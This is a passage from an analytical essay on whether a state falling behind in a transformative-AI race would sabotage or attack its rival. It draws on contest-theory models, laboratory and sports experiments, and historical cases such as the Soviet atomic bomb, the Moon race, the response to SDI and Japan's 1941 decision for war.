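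In a longer contest, the laggard needs a bigger attack. If there are 11 steps between the two finish lines and the leader is one step from winning, a setback of four steps is worth nothing to the laggard, and a setback of five steps is worth about 31. Small attacks are more useful early on, and a laggard that waits until its rival has almost won may no longer be able to do enough damage. In the five-step contest, a one-step setback is worth 42.6 to the laggard when the leader is two steps from winning.

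If losing carries a penalty, even a small setback to the leader has some value to the laggard because it delays defeat. In Agastya and McAfee's contest, with a penalty of 100 and a leader one step from winning, setting the leader back by one step is worth 9 to the laggard, by two steps 17.1, and by three steps 24.4. These values are small because the laggard still expects to lose.

These figures are illustrative. They leave out retaliation and sabotage by the leader and assume that neither player saw the attack coming. If retaliation lowered the laggard's payoff by 50, the two-step attack would not be worthwhile, but the three-step attack would still be worth 40. If both players had known from the start that sabotage was possible, they would have valued every position differently.

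### When everyone can sabotage

Gürtler and Münster (2010), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, analysed a contest in which three players compete over two rounds. In each round, a player can work, which moves it one step forward at no cost, and can also sabotage one rival, which moves that rival one step back at a cost to the saboteur. Whoever is ahead at the end wins, and a random draw decides ties.

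Before the final round, a small lead can be worse than none:

| Leader's advantage over two tied rivals | Who sabotages whom | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each player sabotages one rival | 33% |
| One step | Both rivals sabotage the leader | 0% |
| Two steps | Both rivals sabotage the leader, who sabotages one of them | 50% |
| Three steps or more | Nobody sabotages | 100% |

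If all three players start level, then in one equilibrium none of them works in the first round, even though work is free, because the others would attack whoever moved ahead. There are other equilibria, including one in which everyone works from the start, but Gürtler and Münster consider that one less plausible because it requires players to attack someone other than the leader.

When the leader is three or more steps ahead, its rivals leave it alone because they cannot do enough damage to change the result. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the research, stresses that early restraint also depends on how much damage rivals can do, because a player that could get out of reach in the first round would have every reason to work. An AI leader that expected sabotage might therefore slow down or try to pull away so quickly that an attack would come too late.

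A small lead is dangerous only when there are at least three players. When there are only two and they start level, both work and sabotage in both rounds. The model also covers a final round in which the third player is too far behind to matter, which is closer to the rivalry between the United States and China. If the prize is worth 100, sabotage costs 5, and the leader is one step ahead, the leader sabotages 90 percent of the time and the laggard 10 percent. If the leader sabotages, it is certain to win. The laggard can at best tie, and only if it sabotages and the leader does not, so it wins about once in 200 contests. If the leader is two steps ahead, neither sabotages.

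Another two-player model gives the opposite result. As Chowdhury and Gürtler describe it, Deutscher and colleagues assume that stronger players get more out of productive effort and that effort and sabotage are substitutes. The weaker player therefore works less and sabotages more. This model better describes a trailing state that lacks chips or researchers but has a capable intelligence service. In Gürtler and Münster's model, neither player gives anything up by working, so the laggard never has to choose between work and sabotage.

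If there are several laggards, each would also prefer that another take the risk, since they all benefit when someone sets the leader back. Everyone must also know who the leader is. Gürtler and Münster discuss a model by Ishida in which strong players hide their ability at first so that their rival does not sabotage them later. Secrecy could protect the leader in AI in the same way, but it might also lead a trailing state to overestimate the lead and attack unnecessarily.

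Economists have suggested reducing sabotage by narrowing the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that this also weakens the incentive to work. A leading state could narrow the gap by promising to share its gains, but its rival would find that promise hard to trust.

### Why the leader cannot buy off an attack

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) reports that most scholars of international relations now see war this way, as a failure of bargaining. In this view, power affects which side gets more from a settlement, but not the probability of war. A state's weakness therefore does not explain an attack, because a weak state could accept a worse deal.

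Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* showed that a commitment problem can cause war even if both sides know everything about each other and their aims never change. A rising state cannot bind itself to treat its rival well later, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that preventive wars and several other kinds of conflict share one cause, a large and rapid shift in power. A trailing state could expect such a shift if it believed its rival was close to transformative AI. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a state about to develop superintelligence.

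### How good must the odds be?

Fearon's model of preventive war shows when the trailing state should attack. Two states divide benefits worth 100 every year. The leader proposes a division, and the trailing state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the benefits from then on, which are worth 1,000 today with a discount factor of 0.9.

Suppose the trailing state's chance of winning a war changes only once, after this year. The leader can offer it at most the whole of this year's benefits. From next year, the leader will offer only enough to match what the trailing state could then expect from war. The trailing state attacks now if

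chance now × 1,000 − cost of war > 100 + 0.9 × (chance later × 1,000 − cost of war)

If war would later be worth less than nothing to the trailing state, the term in brackets is zero, since it can simply give in. Otherwise, the condition can be written more generally as

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning a war this year and from next year on, δ is the discount factor, and c is the trailing state's cost of war, measured in years of benefits.

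Suppose the trailing state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war today, and war is worth 300 to it after subtracting a cost of 100. If its chance will fall below about 32 percent next year, it attacks now, even if the leader offers it everything this year. If its chance instead falls to zero over ten years, by four percentage points a year, it never attacks, because the leader can offer it enough each year to make waiting worthwhile.

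Now consider a state that is doomed, in the sense that it will receive nothing from next year on unless it wins a war today. With the same cost of war, its choice depends on its chance of winning:

| Chance of winning today | Value of attacking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −50 | It gives in, even if the leader offers nothing |
| 15% | 50 | It gives in if the leader offers at least half of this year's benefits |
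| 30% | 200 | It attacks, whatever the leader offers |

The dividing line is a 20 percent chance of winning. In general, a doomed state attacks only if its chance of winning exceeds (1 − δ)(1 + c). If war costs 500, that chance must be more than 60 percent, and if war costs 900 or more, the state never attacks. A state facing nuclear retaliation could well face costs that high.

The state in the model doesn't have to be desperate to attack. It is indifferent to risk and chooses the course with the higher average payoff. It is most likely to attack when it is still strong but about to become weak. A state that is already weak has less reason to attack, the opposite of what we would expect if desperation drove the decision.

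A penalty for losing makes the state more willing to attack, but the effect is limited. Suppose defeat brings an extra loss of 500, either next year if the state gives in or this year if it attacks and loses. Attacking is then worthwhile with about a 17 percent chance of winning, instead of 20 percent. Even if the penalty were unlimited, the state would need at least a 10 percent chance, because a failed attack would bring the penalty a year earlier. This limit doesn't apply to the last stands in Agastya and McAfee's model, where a failed effort leaves the laggard no closer to defeat than doing nothing would.

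A more patient state has more reason to launch a preventive attack, which could secure the benefits for good, but less reason to make a last stand, which only delays defeat. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9, a doomed state facing a war that cost 100 would attack if its chance of winning were more than 10 percent.

### Attacks that only buy time

A state loses less by sabotage short of war than by war, but it usually gains less too. Suppose the trailing state receives 50 this year and nothing after that, because its rival will have a decisive advantage. Successful sabotage that delayed the rival by two years would give the trailing state two more years of 50, worth 85.5 today. If the attempt uses up 20, it is worth making when the chance of success is above about 23 percent. If it also carries a one-in-ten risk of a war in which the state would lose 500, that threshold rises to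 about 82 percent.

An attack can also be cheaper than keeping up. Powell points out that states may prefer to fight if the forces needed to deter a rival would cost more in the long run than trying to remove the threat. Suppose staying level costs a state 40 a year, a total worth 400 today. If an attack costs 150 and has an even chance of making that spending unnecessary, it saves 200 on average, leaving the state 50 better off. This no longer holds if the leader rebuilds, since the trailing state would then have to attack repeatedly or go back to spending 40 a year.

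### Would more openness prevent an attack?

Openness would help if a trailing state were about to attack because it overestimated its rival's progress. But if the rival really is about to pull ahead, better information could make an attack more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the late 1930s, which at first did not know how much Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it became more certain that he wanted more than it was willing to concede.

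The trailing state may also be unable to use its ability to attack in bargaining. Fearon writes that before the 1904 war with Russia, Japan's chief of staff gave Japan about an even chance of winning, while Russia's leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could not correct them by explaining its plans, because that would have made the plans less likely to work. A state with a secret way into its rival's systems would face the same difficulty, since the rival would block it as soon as it found out.

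Fearon distinguishes preventive attacks from pre-emptive ones, in which a state strikes because it gains from going first. If each side would win 60 percent of the wars it started and 40 percent of those its rival started, a peaceful division could be safe from attack only if the two sides' combined costs of war were at least 20 percent of what was at stake. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. He thinks it more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer divisions are safe.

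### When weakening rebels change tactics or withdraw

Rebels against a government face a similar choice between building up strength and doing damage. *Rebel Tactics* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2013) models rebel leaders who can fight a conventional war, use irregular tactics such as terrorism and guerrilla attacks, or withdraw for good. Conventional war needs many fighters, but a few extremists can carry out irregular attacks.

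In the model, the rebels' return depends on their capacity, which includes weapons, money and organisation, and on the share of the population that fights for them. To take an example, suppose the returns are

Conventional war: capacity × 10 × share of the population fighting

Irregular tactics: capacity × (2 × share of the population fighting + 3)

Conventional war is then better if more than 37.5 percent of the population fights, and irregular tactics are better below that. A loss of capacity lowers the returns to both in proportion, so it affects the choice only indirectly, because people stop joining a movement that looks weak.

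A successful government campaign can therefore lead to more terrorism. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may explain the 2010 Moscow subway bombings, after Russian forces weakened the rebels in Chechnya. He also cites the Irish Republican Army, which turned to guerrilla tactics and assassinations after losing the civil war of the early 1920s. These cases illustrate the model, but he did not choose them to test it.

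If the government weakens the rebels further, they withdraw. Suppose nobody else will fight for them and peace is worth 2 to the leaders in each period. Irregular tactics bring in three times their capacity, so in the last period they withdraw if their capacity is below 0.67. When there is another period to come, they hold out longer, because their luck may change and they can still withdraw later. How much longer depends on how uncertain the future is. With a discount factor of 0.9, the example gives these results:

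| Capacity in the next period | Capacity below which the leaders withdraw now |
|---|---|
| The same as now | 0.67 |
| 50% higher or 50% lower, equally likely | 0.58 |
| Double or nothing, equally likely | 0.51 |

Rebels with a capacity of 0.55 would therefore withdraw in the second case but fight on in the third, even though their average prospects are the same. Bueno de Mesquita compares this to gambling for resurrection, but the leaders in the model are not trying to keep their jobs at their followers' expense, and they cannot win outright.

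The rebel leaders' prospects in peacetime also affect their choice. In the model, irregular conflict is most likely when life outside the rebellion is neither very good nor very bad. If it is very bad, enough people join for the rebels to fight a conventional war. If it is good enough, even the leaders prefer peace. Bueno de Mesquita therefore suggests that governments could end some irregular conflicts by offering rebel leaders a better alternative, such as immunity from prosecution.

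The comparison with rebels suggests that a state losing the AI race might turn to sabotage when it no longer has the resources to compete, and stop when sabotage achieves little or being the second power looks tolerable. However, rebels are already at war, so switching tactics may bring them little extra retaliation, while a state at peace could start a war with its first attack. The rebels also hold out partly because they cannot return once they have withdrawn. A state that could rejoin the AI race later would have less reason to keep fighting.

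## How do people behave when they fall behind in experiments and sport?

In laboratory contests, people who fall behind usually put in less effort than the leader, but far more than theory predicts. In several sports, contestants who are behind take more risks. The clearest evidence comes from weightlifting, where the lifters who take the most risks are a few places behind the leader, not at the bottom.

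### After losing the first round

Economists test contest theory by having volunteers bid real money against each other, with the bids standing in for effort.

In *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2012), 108 students each played 20 contests against changing opponents. The first player to win two rounds won a prize worth $4. In the plain version, a lottery decided each round. In theory, a player who lost the first round should have bid only a third as much as the winner in the second, because winning it would only lead to another expensive round. In another version, each round also carried a $1 prize, and the first-round loser should have bid three-fifths as much as the winner.

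In these two versions, first-round losers bid about 80 percent as much as winners. They bid more than they had in the first round, although theory predicted a sharp drop. In the plain version, they won the second round 39 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 25 percent.

The third version kept the $1 prizes but made luck more important. A player who bid 50 against a rival's 30 had a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 63 percent in the other versions. Theory predicts no discouragement under these rules, and first-round losers did bid almost exactly as much as winners. So the players responded to the incentives that theory identifies, but less strongly than predicted. They also generally spent too much, almost twice the predicted amount in the plain version.

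Zou and Cai, in *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*, tested whether an element of luck keeps trailing players competing. Each of the 120 participants played 12 contests in which the higher bidder always won and 12 in which a lottery decided the winner. The first player to win two battles received 1,000 tokens, worth $10. The table shows average bids in contests with three players.

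| Rule and battle | Predicted bid by players behind | Actual bid by players behind | Actual bid by leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher bidder wins, second battle | 0 | 254 | 344 |
| Higher bidder wins, third battle | 0 | 159 | 383 |
| Lottery, second battle | 31 | 207 | 300 |
| Lottery, third battle | 0 | 164 | 278 |

Players who were behind bid heavily both when luck helped decide the winner and when the higher bidder always won. In the second battle, they bid slightly more under the rule without luck. This fits poorly with the theory, which treats luck as a main reason for a laggard to keep trying. When the higher bidder always won, the three players together spent more than twice what the prize was worth.

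Players were more discouraged in contests with six players. Those who were behind in the second battle bid 156 tokens when the higher bidder won and 131 in the lottery, and they dropped out more often. More players also sat out a battle and then came back.

### Tugs-of-war and last stands

In Konrad and Kovenock's model of a tug-of-war, the fighting is over once one player pulls ahead. Deck and Sheremeta (2018), in *The tug-of-war in the laboratory*, report what they believe to be the first tug-of-war experiment. Their subjects often bid less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones. Bids also tended to rise the longer the contest lasted, contrary to the prediction.

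Deck and Sheremeta also tested three changes that should have reduced bids equally: a smaller prize, greater impatience and a larger lead needed to win. The larger lead reduced bids the most. Needing a larger lead seems to discourage people more than its effect on their expected winnings justifies. If governments react the same way, a trailing state's effort may depend heavily on how large a lead it thinks would be decisive.

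Gelder and Kovenock had two players compete to be the first to win four battles, with the higher bidder winning each one. They found more escalation than last stands or surrender. The averages gave the theory mixed support, partly because they combined people who behaved very differently. When Gelder and Kovenock sorted the players into types, they found that the size of the penalty for losing affected how common last stands and surrender were.

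For a forecast about one state, the variety of types may matter more than the average. An average bid of half the leader's could mean that every laggard bids half as much as the leader, or that half of them quit and the rest match the leader. We could not tell from the average which type of government runs the trailing state.

### Laboratory patent races

Patent-race experiments more closely resemble competition over a technology, but their results conflict on whether falling behind discourages players. In Zizzo's (2002) *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, players raced to complete ten steps, with luck affecting their progress. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were moderately far behind, and followers did not drop out when the gap widened. Mago and colleagues point out that Zizzo's players had limited budgets. Some of their choices may therefore reflect the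 difficulty of spreading money over a long race rather than their reaction to being ahead or behind.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, studied a patent race in which investment produced progress with certainty. In each period, a player chose to invest nothing, a little or a lot. If both players invested, each also gained one extra step by learning from the other. Their model predicts that a follower two or more steps behind invests nothing.

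As predicted, players who were level invested most, leaders came next and followers invested least. Players who started behind also won less often. But gaining an extra step from the rival's research in one round led players to invest more in the next. A state trailing in AI can also learn from its rival's published methods, but only if it still has researchers able to use them, so it would lose this benefit if it stopped investing altogether.

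Kassab and Xie also describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues on firms that innovate step by step. Fiercer competition in the product market led firms that were level with their rivals to invest more in research and laggards to invest less, probably because catching up is worth less if they would then have to share the market with an aggressive rival.

Some technological rivalries have no final winner. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) reports an experiment on races that continue indefinitely and offer repeated prizes. In theory, a small change in the conditions can decide whether competition lasts or one firm becomes entrenched as leader. The players responded much less to such changes than theory predicts, and in most versions of the experiment one player became entrenched. People can keep spending more than theory recommends and still fail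 to catch up.

### How often do laggards quit?

The most precise figures come from *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, an experiment by Goel, Yan and Zeidel with 180 students in Abu Dhabi. Two players bid in two stages for a prize of 20 dirhams, about $5. Bids from both stages counted towards the total, so the higher bidder in the first stage had a head start in the second. In one version, each player saw the other's exact first-stage bid before deciding whether to bid again.

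In theory, the chance that a player bids nothing more should equal the gap divided by the prize. As in other contests, money already spent should not matter. The regression estimates imply the following chances of quitting:

| Gap after the first stage | Predicted | Laggard had bid nothing so far | Laggard had already bid 5 dirhams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dirhams | 25% | 36% | 19% |
| 10 dirhams | 50% | 48% | 32% |
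| 15 dirhams | 75% | 55% | 38% |

These rough estimates suggest that laggards react too weakly to the size of the gap. Some quit when they are only slightly behind, and many continue when they are very far behind. Those who have already invested are less likely to quit. Goel and colleagues see this as a sign of the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing because of money one cannot recover. But keen competitors may bid more in both stages, in which case the earlier bid did not cause the later one.

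Leaders did not relax as predicted either. Under the theory, a leader 10 dirhams ahead of a rival who had bid nothing should have stopped bidding half the time. Leaders in this position stopped only about 15 percent of the time, so laggards had less chance of overtaking them than the theory assumes.

Mago and colleagues discuss several reasons for overspending. People may enjoy winning for its own sake, want to beat their opponent more than they want to make money, overestimate small chances, or make mistakes. A government could overspend for the same reasons, particularly if its leaders see second place as humiliating.

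### Risk among weightlifters

In sport, risk is usually easier to observe than effort. Weightlifting is especially useful because athletes announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can see the choice separately from the result. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful attempt in each counts towards the final score. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the attempt succeeds but makes failure more likely.

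In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared the weights each athlete chose at different points in the same competition, which removes differences in ability between athletes.

| Place before the attempt | Extra weight chosen, compared with being in first place |
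|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.4 kg |
| 3rd | 0.5 kg |
| 4th | 0.7 kg |
| 6th | 0.9 kg |
| 10th | 0.8 kg |
| 13th | 0.6 kg |
| 18th or lower | No clear difference |

Risk-taking peaks at sixth place and then declines. When Genakos and Pagliero also used methods that allow for the effect of earlier attempts on an athlete's current place, the peak stayed at sixth but rose to at least 1.8 kg, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next.

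This pattern is consistent with how medals are awarded. The extra risk athletes take rises noticeably between third and fourth place, where they no longer have a medal to protect. Lower down, a medal becomes so unlikely that attempting a heavier lift does little to help. Athletes at the bottom may also want a respectable score, which a reckless attempt would jeopardize.

Athletes were also at least 10 percent more likely to lift a given weight when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. Genakos and Pagliero think the leaders were probably performing worse under pressure, since failures were also more common at more prestigious competitions. They could not observe effort directly, but we would expect trailing athletes to fail more often if they had given up.

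### Other sports and fund managers

Studies of other sports mostly find that trailing contestants take risks. Genakos and Pagliero cite a 2005 study by Grund and Gürtler, which found that losing football teams were more likely to make risky substitutions. Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann (2013) found that trailing NBA basketball teams attempted more three-point shots, which miss more often but are worth more points. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (2022) found that professional biathletes took more risk when competition was more intense. Intensity depended on both the number of rivals and their relative standing.

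The stakes are larger in investment funds. Investors put much of their new money into the year's best performers, so a manager who is behind in June may gain a lot from a lucky second half. Genakos and Pagliero report that Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and Chevalier and Ellison (1997) found that the returns of mutual funds with poor mid-year results became more volatile afterwards.

*Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) disputed this result. Busse used daily instead of monthly returns and found that the effect disappeared. He traced the earlier result to correlation between successive days' returns, which distorts risk estimates based on monthly figures. Weightlifting provides better evidence because lifters announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers don't have to infer risk from results, as they usually do with fund managers.

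Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, found that fund managers who were behind took more risk to catch up when their jobs were fairly safe. When they were more likely to be dismissed, they took less risk than the managers who were ahead. This seems to contradict the idea that leaders gamble when they fear losing office. One possible explanation is that fund managers with mediocre results may keep their jobs by avoiding a disaster, but caution can't save a ruler who expects to lose office after any defeat.

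### Do discouragement and gambling appear together?

None of these experiments let a trailing player choose both how hard to try and how much risk to take, so they cannot show whether the same person would cut effort and gamble. Together, the studies suggest that both responses depend on the size of the gap. Laboratory players slightly behind usually keep competing, and weightlifters within reach of a medal take extra risk. As the gap grows, laboratory players quit more often and weightlifters stop taking extra risk.

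This resembles the sequence in Liu's model, where a laggard gambles for a while and then drops out. But the weightlifters at the bottom stayed in the competition and chose weights as cautiously as the leaders did. Athletes abandoned only about 1 percent of the lifts they had announced. A state far behind could likewise keep a sensible AI programme for its ordinary benefits, without giving up or gambling.

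Rank, however, is an imperfect measure of how far behind a competitor is. A weightlifter in sixth place may be only a few kilograms behind the leader, while a state in second place may be years behind. If two states are far ahead of everyone else, the gap between them is a better guide to the trailing state's behavior than its rank.

### How much carries over to states?

The tendency to keep competing probably carries over to states, but laboratory results are a poor guide to how strong it will be. Someone who overspends for a $4 prize loses little and may enjoy the contest. A government that overspends on AI has to cut other programmes or borrow, and its finance ministry will probably object. But a government that expects defeat to threaten its survival has a far stronger reason to persist than a student in an experiment.

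Players in the experiment by Mago and colleagues overspent less with practice, though they still overspent substantially in the last five of the 20 contests. Kassab and Xie's players also behaved more as the theory predicts in the second half of their sessions. States will not get to practise a race for transformative AI, so the early rounds of these experiments may be the better guide to their behaviour. That makes a quick and complete surrender less likely than the theory suggests.

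In most of these experiments, the players also know the prize, the rules and who is ahead. The students in Abu Dhabi who were far behind quit less often than predicted, even when they could see the exact gap. A government that is unsure how far behind it is can more easily persuade itself that it still has a chance.

A strength of the evidence on risk is that athletes and fund managers have careers at stake, but their losses are limited. A weightlifter who fails a lift keeps their best earlier one, and a fund manager gambles mostly with other people's money. These cases are a reasonable guide to whether a trailing state would bet its research budget on an unproven method, but a much weaker guide to whether it would release an AI system that might escape its control.

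These experiments provide the least evidence about attacks on the leader. Players could not steal from a rival, damage its earlier progress or negotiate a settlement, and nobody could retaliate after the contest. Both players who kept bidding and players who quit might have preferred sabotage if it had been available.

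## What have states done when a rival neared a decisive technology?

States that trailed in a technology have mostly kept working on it or found a cheaper way to counter it, without attacking the leader. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a rival's decisive advantage has led states into preventive war. Japan in 1941 is a clear example, although it was losing access to oil and no new technology was involved. The Soviet Union trailed the United States in three technological contests and did not go to war over any of them.

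| Case | How far behind | Expected cost of losing | Gambles available | Retaliation feared | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and the atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Four years | American pressure in Europe, with no means of answering an atomic attack | Invade Western Europe | Atomic bombing | Copied the bomb and kept crises small |
| Soviet Moon programme, 1964–74 | Three years late in starting | Prestige | Skip tests, fly crews in unproven spacecraft | None | Took technical risks, lost, continued for almost five years, then stopped |
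| Soviet Union and American missile defence, 1983–91 | Neither side had working weapons | A weaker nuclear deterrent | Match the programme, attack satellites | War, or the loss of an arms agreement | Began to match it, then planned cheap countermeasures |
| Japan, 1941 | An economy less than a fifth the size of America's | Its position in China, and dependence on American oil | Go to war | A long war against a stronger enemy | Attacked |

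### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Stalin had treated the gap as urgent. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he put Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of his secret police, in charge of a crash programme, and in January 1946 he told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, not to look for cheap methods. The country had lost about 27 million people in the war and was about to suffer a famine. Even so, the programme employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, according to a 1950 CIA estimate.

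The Soviet Union saved time by copying the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence the design. Soviet physicists had their own design, which weighed about half as much and was expected to have roughly twice the explosive power. But the leadership tested the copy first because it knew that the American bomb worked, and the Soviet design was not tested until 1951. Because espionage had given the Soviet Union a safe way to catch up, it did not need to gamble on a better bomb.

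Stalin did have a large military gamble available. In 1948 the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could muster about ten to resist an attack in Europe. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun the continent in between two and six months. The American arsenal was still small, but it was growing fast:

| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
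| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry atomic bombs, and a crew of 39 needed almost two days to assemble each bomb. If Stalin had wanted to fight, his best chance was early, before the American monopoly became more dangerous. Instead, he gave up his claim to an occupation zone in Japan in 1945 when President Harry Truman refused it, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, and dropped his demands on Turkey.

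Stalin took a bigger risk in June 1948, when the Western powers were preparing to create a West German state. Soviet forces cut the road, rail and river routes to West Berlin. But they did not jam the radar that guided the Western airlift, they kept helping to manage air traffic over the city, and they allowed a good deal of trade with the surrounding Soviet zone. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 and accepted a political defeat. Soviet leaders clearly feared American atomic bombs in these years, although there is little direct evidence that they discussed an American nuclear response when they planned the blockade.

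Stalin had good reason to wait. A Soviet bomb would greatly reduce the American advantage even if the United States had many more bombs, so coming second was worth almost as much as coming first. He also had no good way to attack the American programme, because the Soviet Union lacked a bomber force that could reach the weapons plants. A state that trails in AI would have a similar reason to wait only if a second-best system could protect it from the best one.

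### The race to the Moon

After the Soviet Union put the first person in space in April 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked his advisers for a space project that the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun replied that the country had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first, because a landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had. The Soviet lead in existing rockets would therefore matter little. Kennedy announced the goal in May. In a contest for prestige, a trailing state can sometimes cancel the leader's head start by choosing a new, sufficiently distant goal.

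The Soviet leadership did not formally commit to a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy proposed an American one. It also divided the work between rival design bureaus. The United States spent about $25 billion on Apollo. The Soviet landing programme had cost about 3.6 billion roubles by the start of 1973, or $4 billion at the official 1960s exchange rate, though that rate is a poor guide to the real burden.

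Soviet managers tried to make up the time by taking technical risks. Their Moon rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage, but to save time and money they never built a stand to test-fire the whole stage before launch. In April 1967 they launched the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov in the new Soyuz spacecraft, although all its uncrewed test flights had gone badly wrong. He died when the spacecraft's parachute failed.

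The Soviets were more careful in 1968. In September an uncrewed Soviet craft, Zond 5, flew around the Moon and returned, and a crew might have made the same trip before the Americans did. But the next craft lost cabin pressure and crashed on landing in November, and no cosmonauts flew. In December NASA sent three astronauts around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V rocket, which had suffered engine failures on its previous flight. NASA's lunar lander was late, and the CIA had warned that a Soviet crew might go first. The United States, which was closer to winning, thus took the more dramatic gamble, partly because it feared losing its lead.

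On 3 July 1969, as the American landing approached, a Soviet N1 rocket exploded and wrecked its launch pad. Ten days later, the Soviet Union tried a cheaper long shot by launching a robotic probe, Luna 15, to collect lunar soil and bring it back before the Apollo 11 astronauts returned. The probe crashed on the Moon while they were still there.

After losing the race to the Moon, the Soviet Union launched its N1 rocket twice more, in 1971 and 1972, and both flights failed. By then it was focusing more on space stations, where it could still be first, and it launched the first one in 1971. A new chief designer suspended the N1 in May 1974, although improved rockets were close to ready. The Soviet Union gambled and then dropped out, as the laggard does in Liu's model, but a player that cared only about being first would have dropped out years earlier.

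Secrecy made it easier for the Soviet Union to accept losing the Moon race. Soviet officials denied that they had been in a race, and the public did not learn the details until 1989. The low stakes also limit what we can infer from this case. Losing damaged Soviet prestige but threatened nobody's security, so the leadership had little reason to consider attacking Apollo.

### The response to Star Wars

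On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would try to build a defence against ballistic missiles. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", and his administration planned to spend about $26 billion on it over five years. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use its defences to stop the remaining Soviet missiles. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructed their response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior defence industry adviser at the Communist Party's Central Committee.

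A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that neither side was likely to deploy even prototypes of laser weapons and similar devices before about 2000. The Soviet Union therefore had time, but its defence industry saw an opportunity and lobbied for a programme to match SDI. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research packages, one on ground-based missile defence and one on space weapons. They were meant to prepare the technology by 1995 in case the country needed it, but did not commit the country to deploying anything.

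Most of the projects were older than SDI. The ministries even included the Mir space station and ordinary communication satellites, probably to protect their funding. Podvig therefore thinks the response probably did not measurably strain the Soviet economy. A sudden rise in the number of projects that a trailing state labels as a response to its rival may similarly overstate how much its effort has grown.

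The space laser project Skif shows how quickly the Soviet leadership changed its mind. Engineers had worked on it since 1976 without producing a suitable laser. In 1985 the government ordered them to fly a mock-up as early as 1986. In October 1986 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, nearly reached a sweeping arms agreement at Reykjavik but could not agree on missile defence. Soviet leaders now saw weapon tests in space as an obstacle to a deal, and in February 1987 officials cancelled the Skif experiments that looked most like weapon tests. The craft took off on 15 May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. By September all work on a successor had stopped.

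Two days after the Reykjavik meeting, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had asked for ways to defeat an American defence instead of copying it. The plans it received in July 1987 mostly used proven technology and were relatively cheap:

- Missiles could burn their fuel faster, spin to spread the heat of a laser, or release decoys.
- A heavy missile could split into as many as ten separate upper stages early in its flight, so that the defence had more targets to hit.
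- Interceptors could destroy the American satellites on which the defence depended. Designers at one point discussed putting up to 100 of them on existing missiles.

The Soviet Union never carried out the planned changes to its missiles, because it would have needed them only if arms control failed or the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. But knowing that it could counter SDI gave the leadership the confidence to negotiate. Later in 1987 it stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

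Supporters of Reagan's policy argue that SDI confronted the Soviet Union with a race it could not afford and so helped win the Cold War. Podvig finds that SDI complicated arms control and strengthened the officials who wanted a confrontation. On either account, the Soviet Union did not attack, though it planned to destroy American satellites if, and only if, the United States deployed the system.

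A missile defence is unusually easy to counter because even a few warheads that get through can destroy cities. AI might not have such an obvious weakness. The Soviet leadership also had at least a decade to find a countermeasure, and a state might have less time if its rival's AI were improving rapidly.

### Japan's decision for war

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina, from which it could threaten the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japan's assets on 26 July, and the freeze soon became a complete oil embargo. Japanese officials thought their oil stocks would last two years at most.

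Japan's military position was also about to worsen. The American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's, and in 1940 Congress had approved a 70 percent expansion of the navy. Japanese planners estimated their fleet at about 70 percent of the size of the American one in 1941, but expected the ratio to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944.

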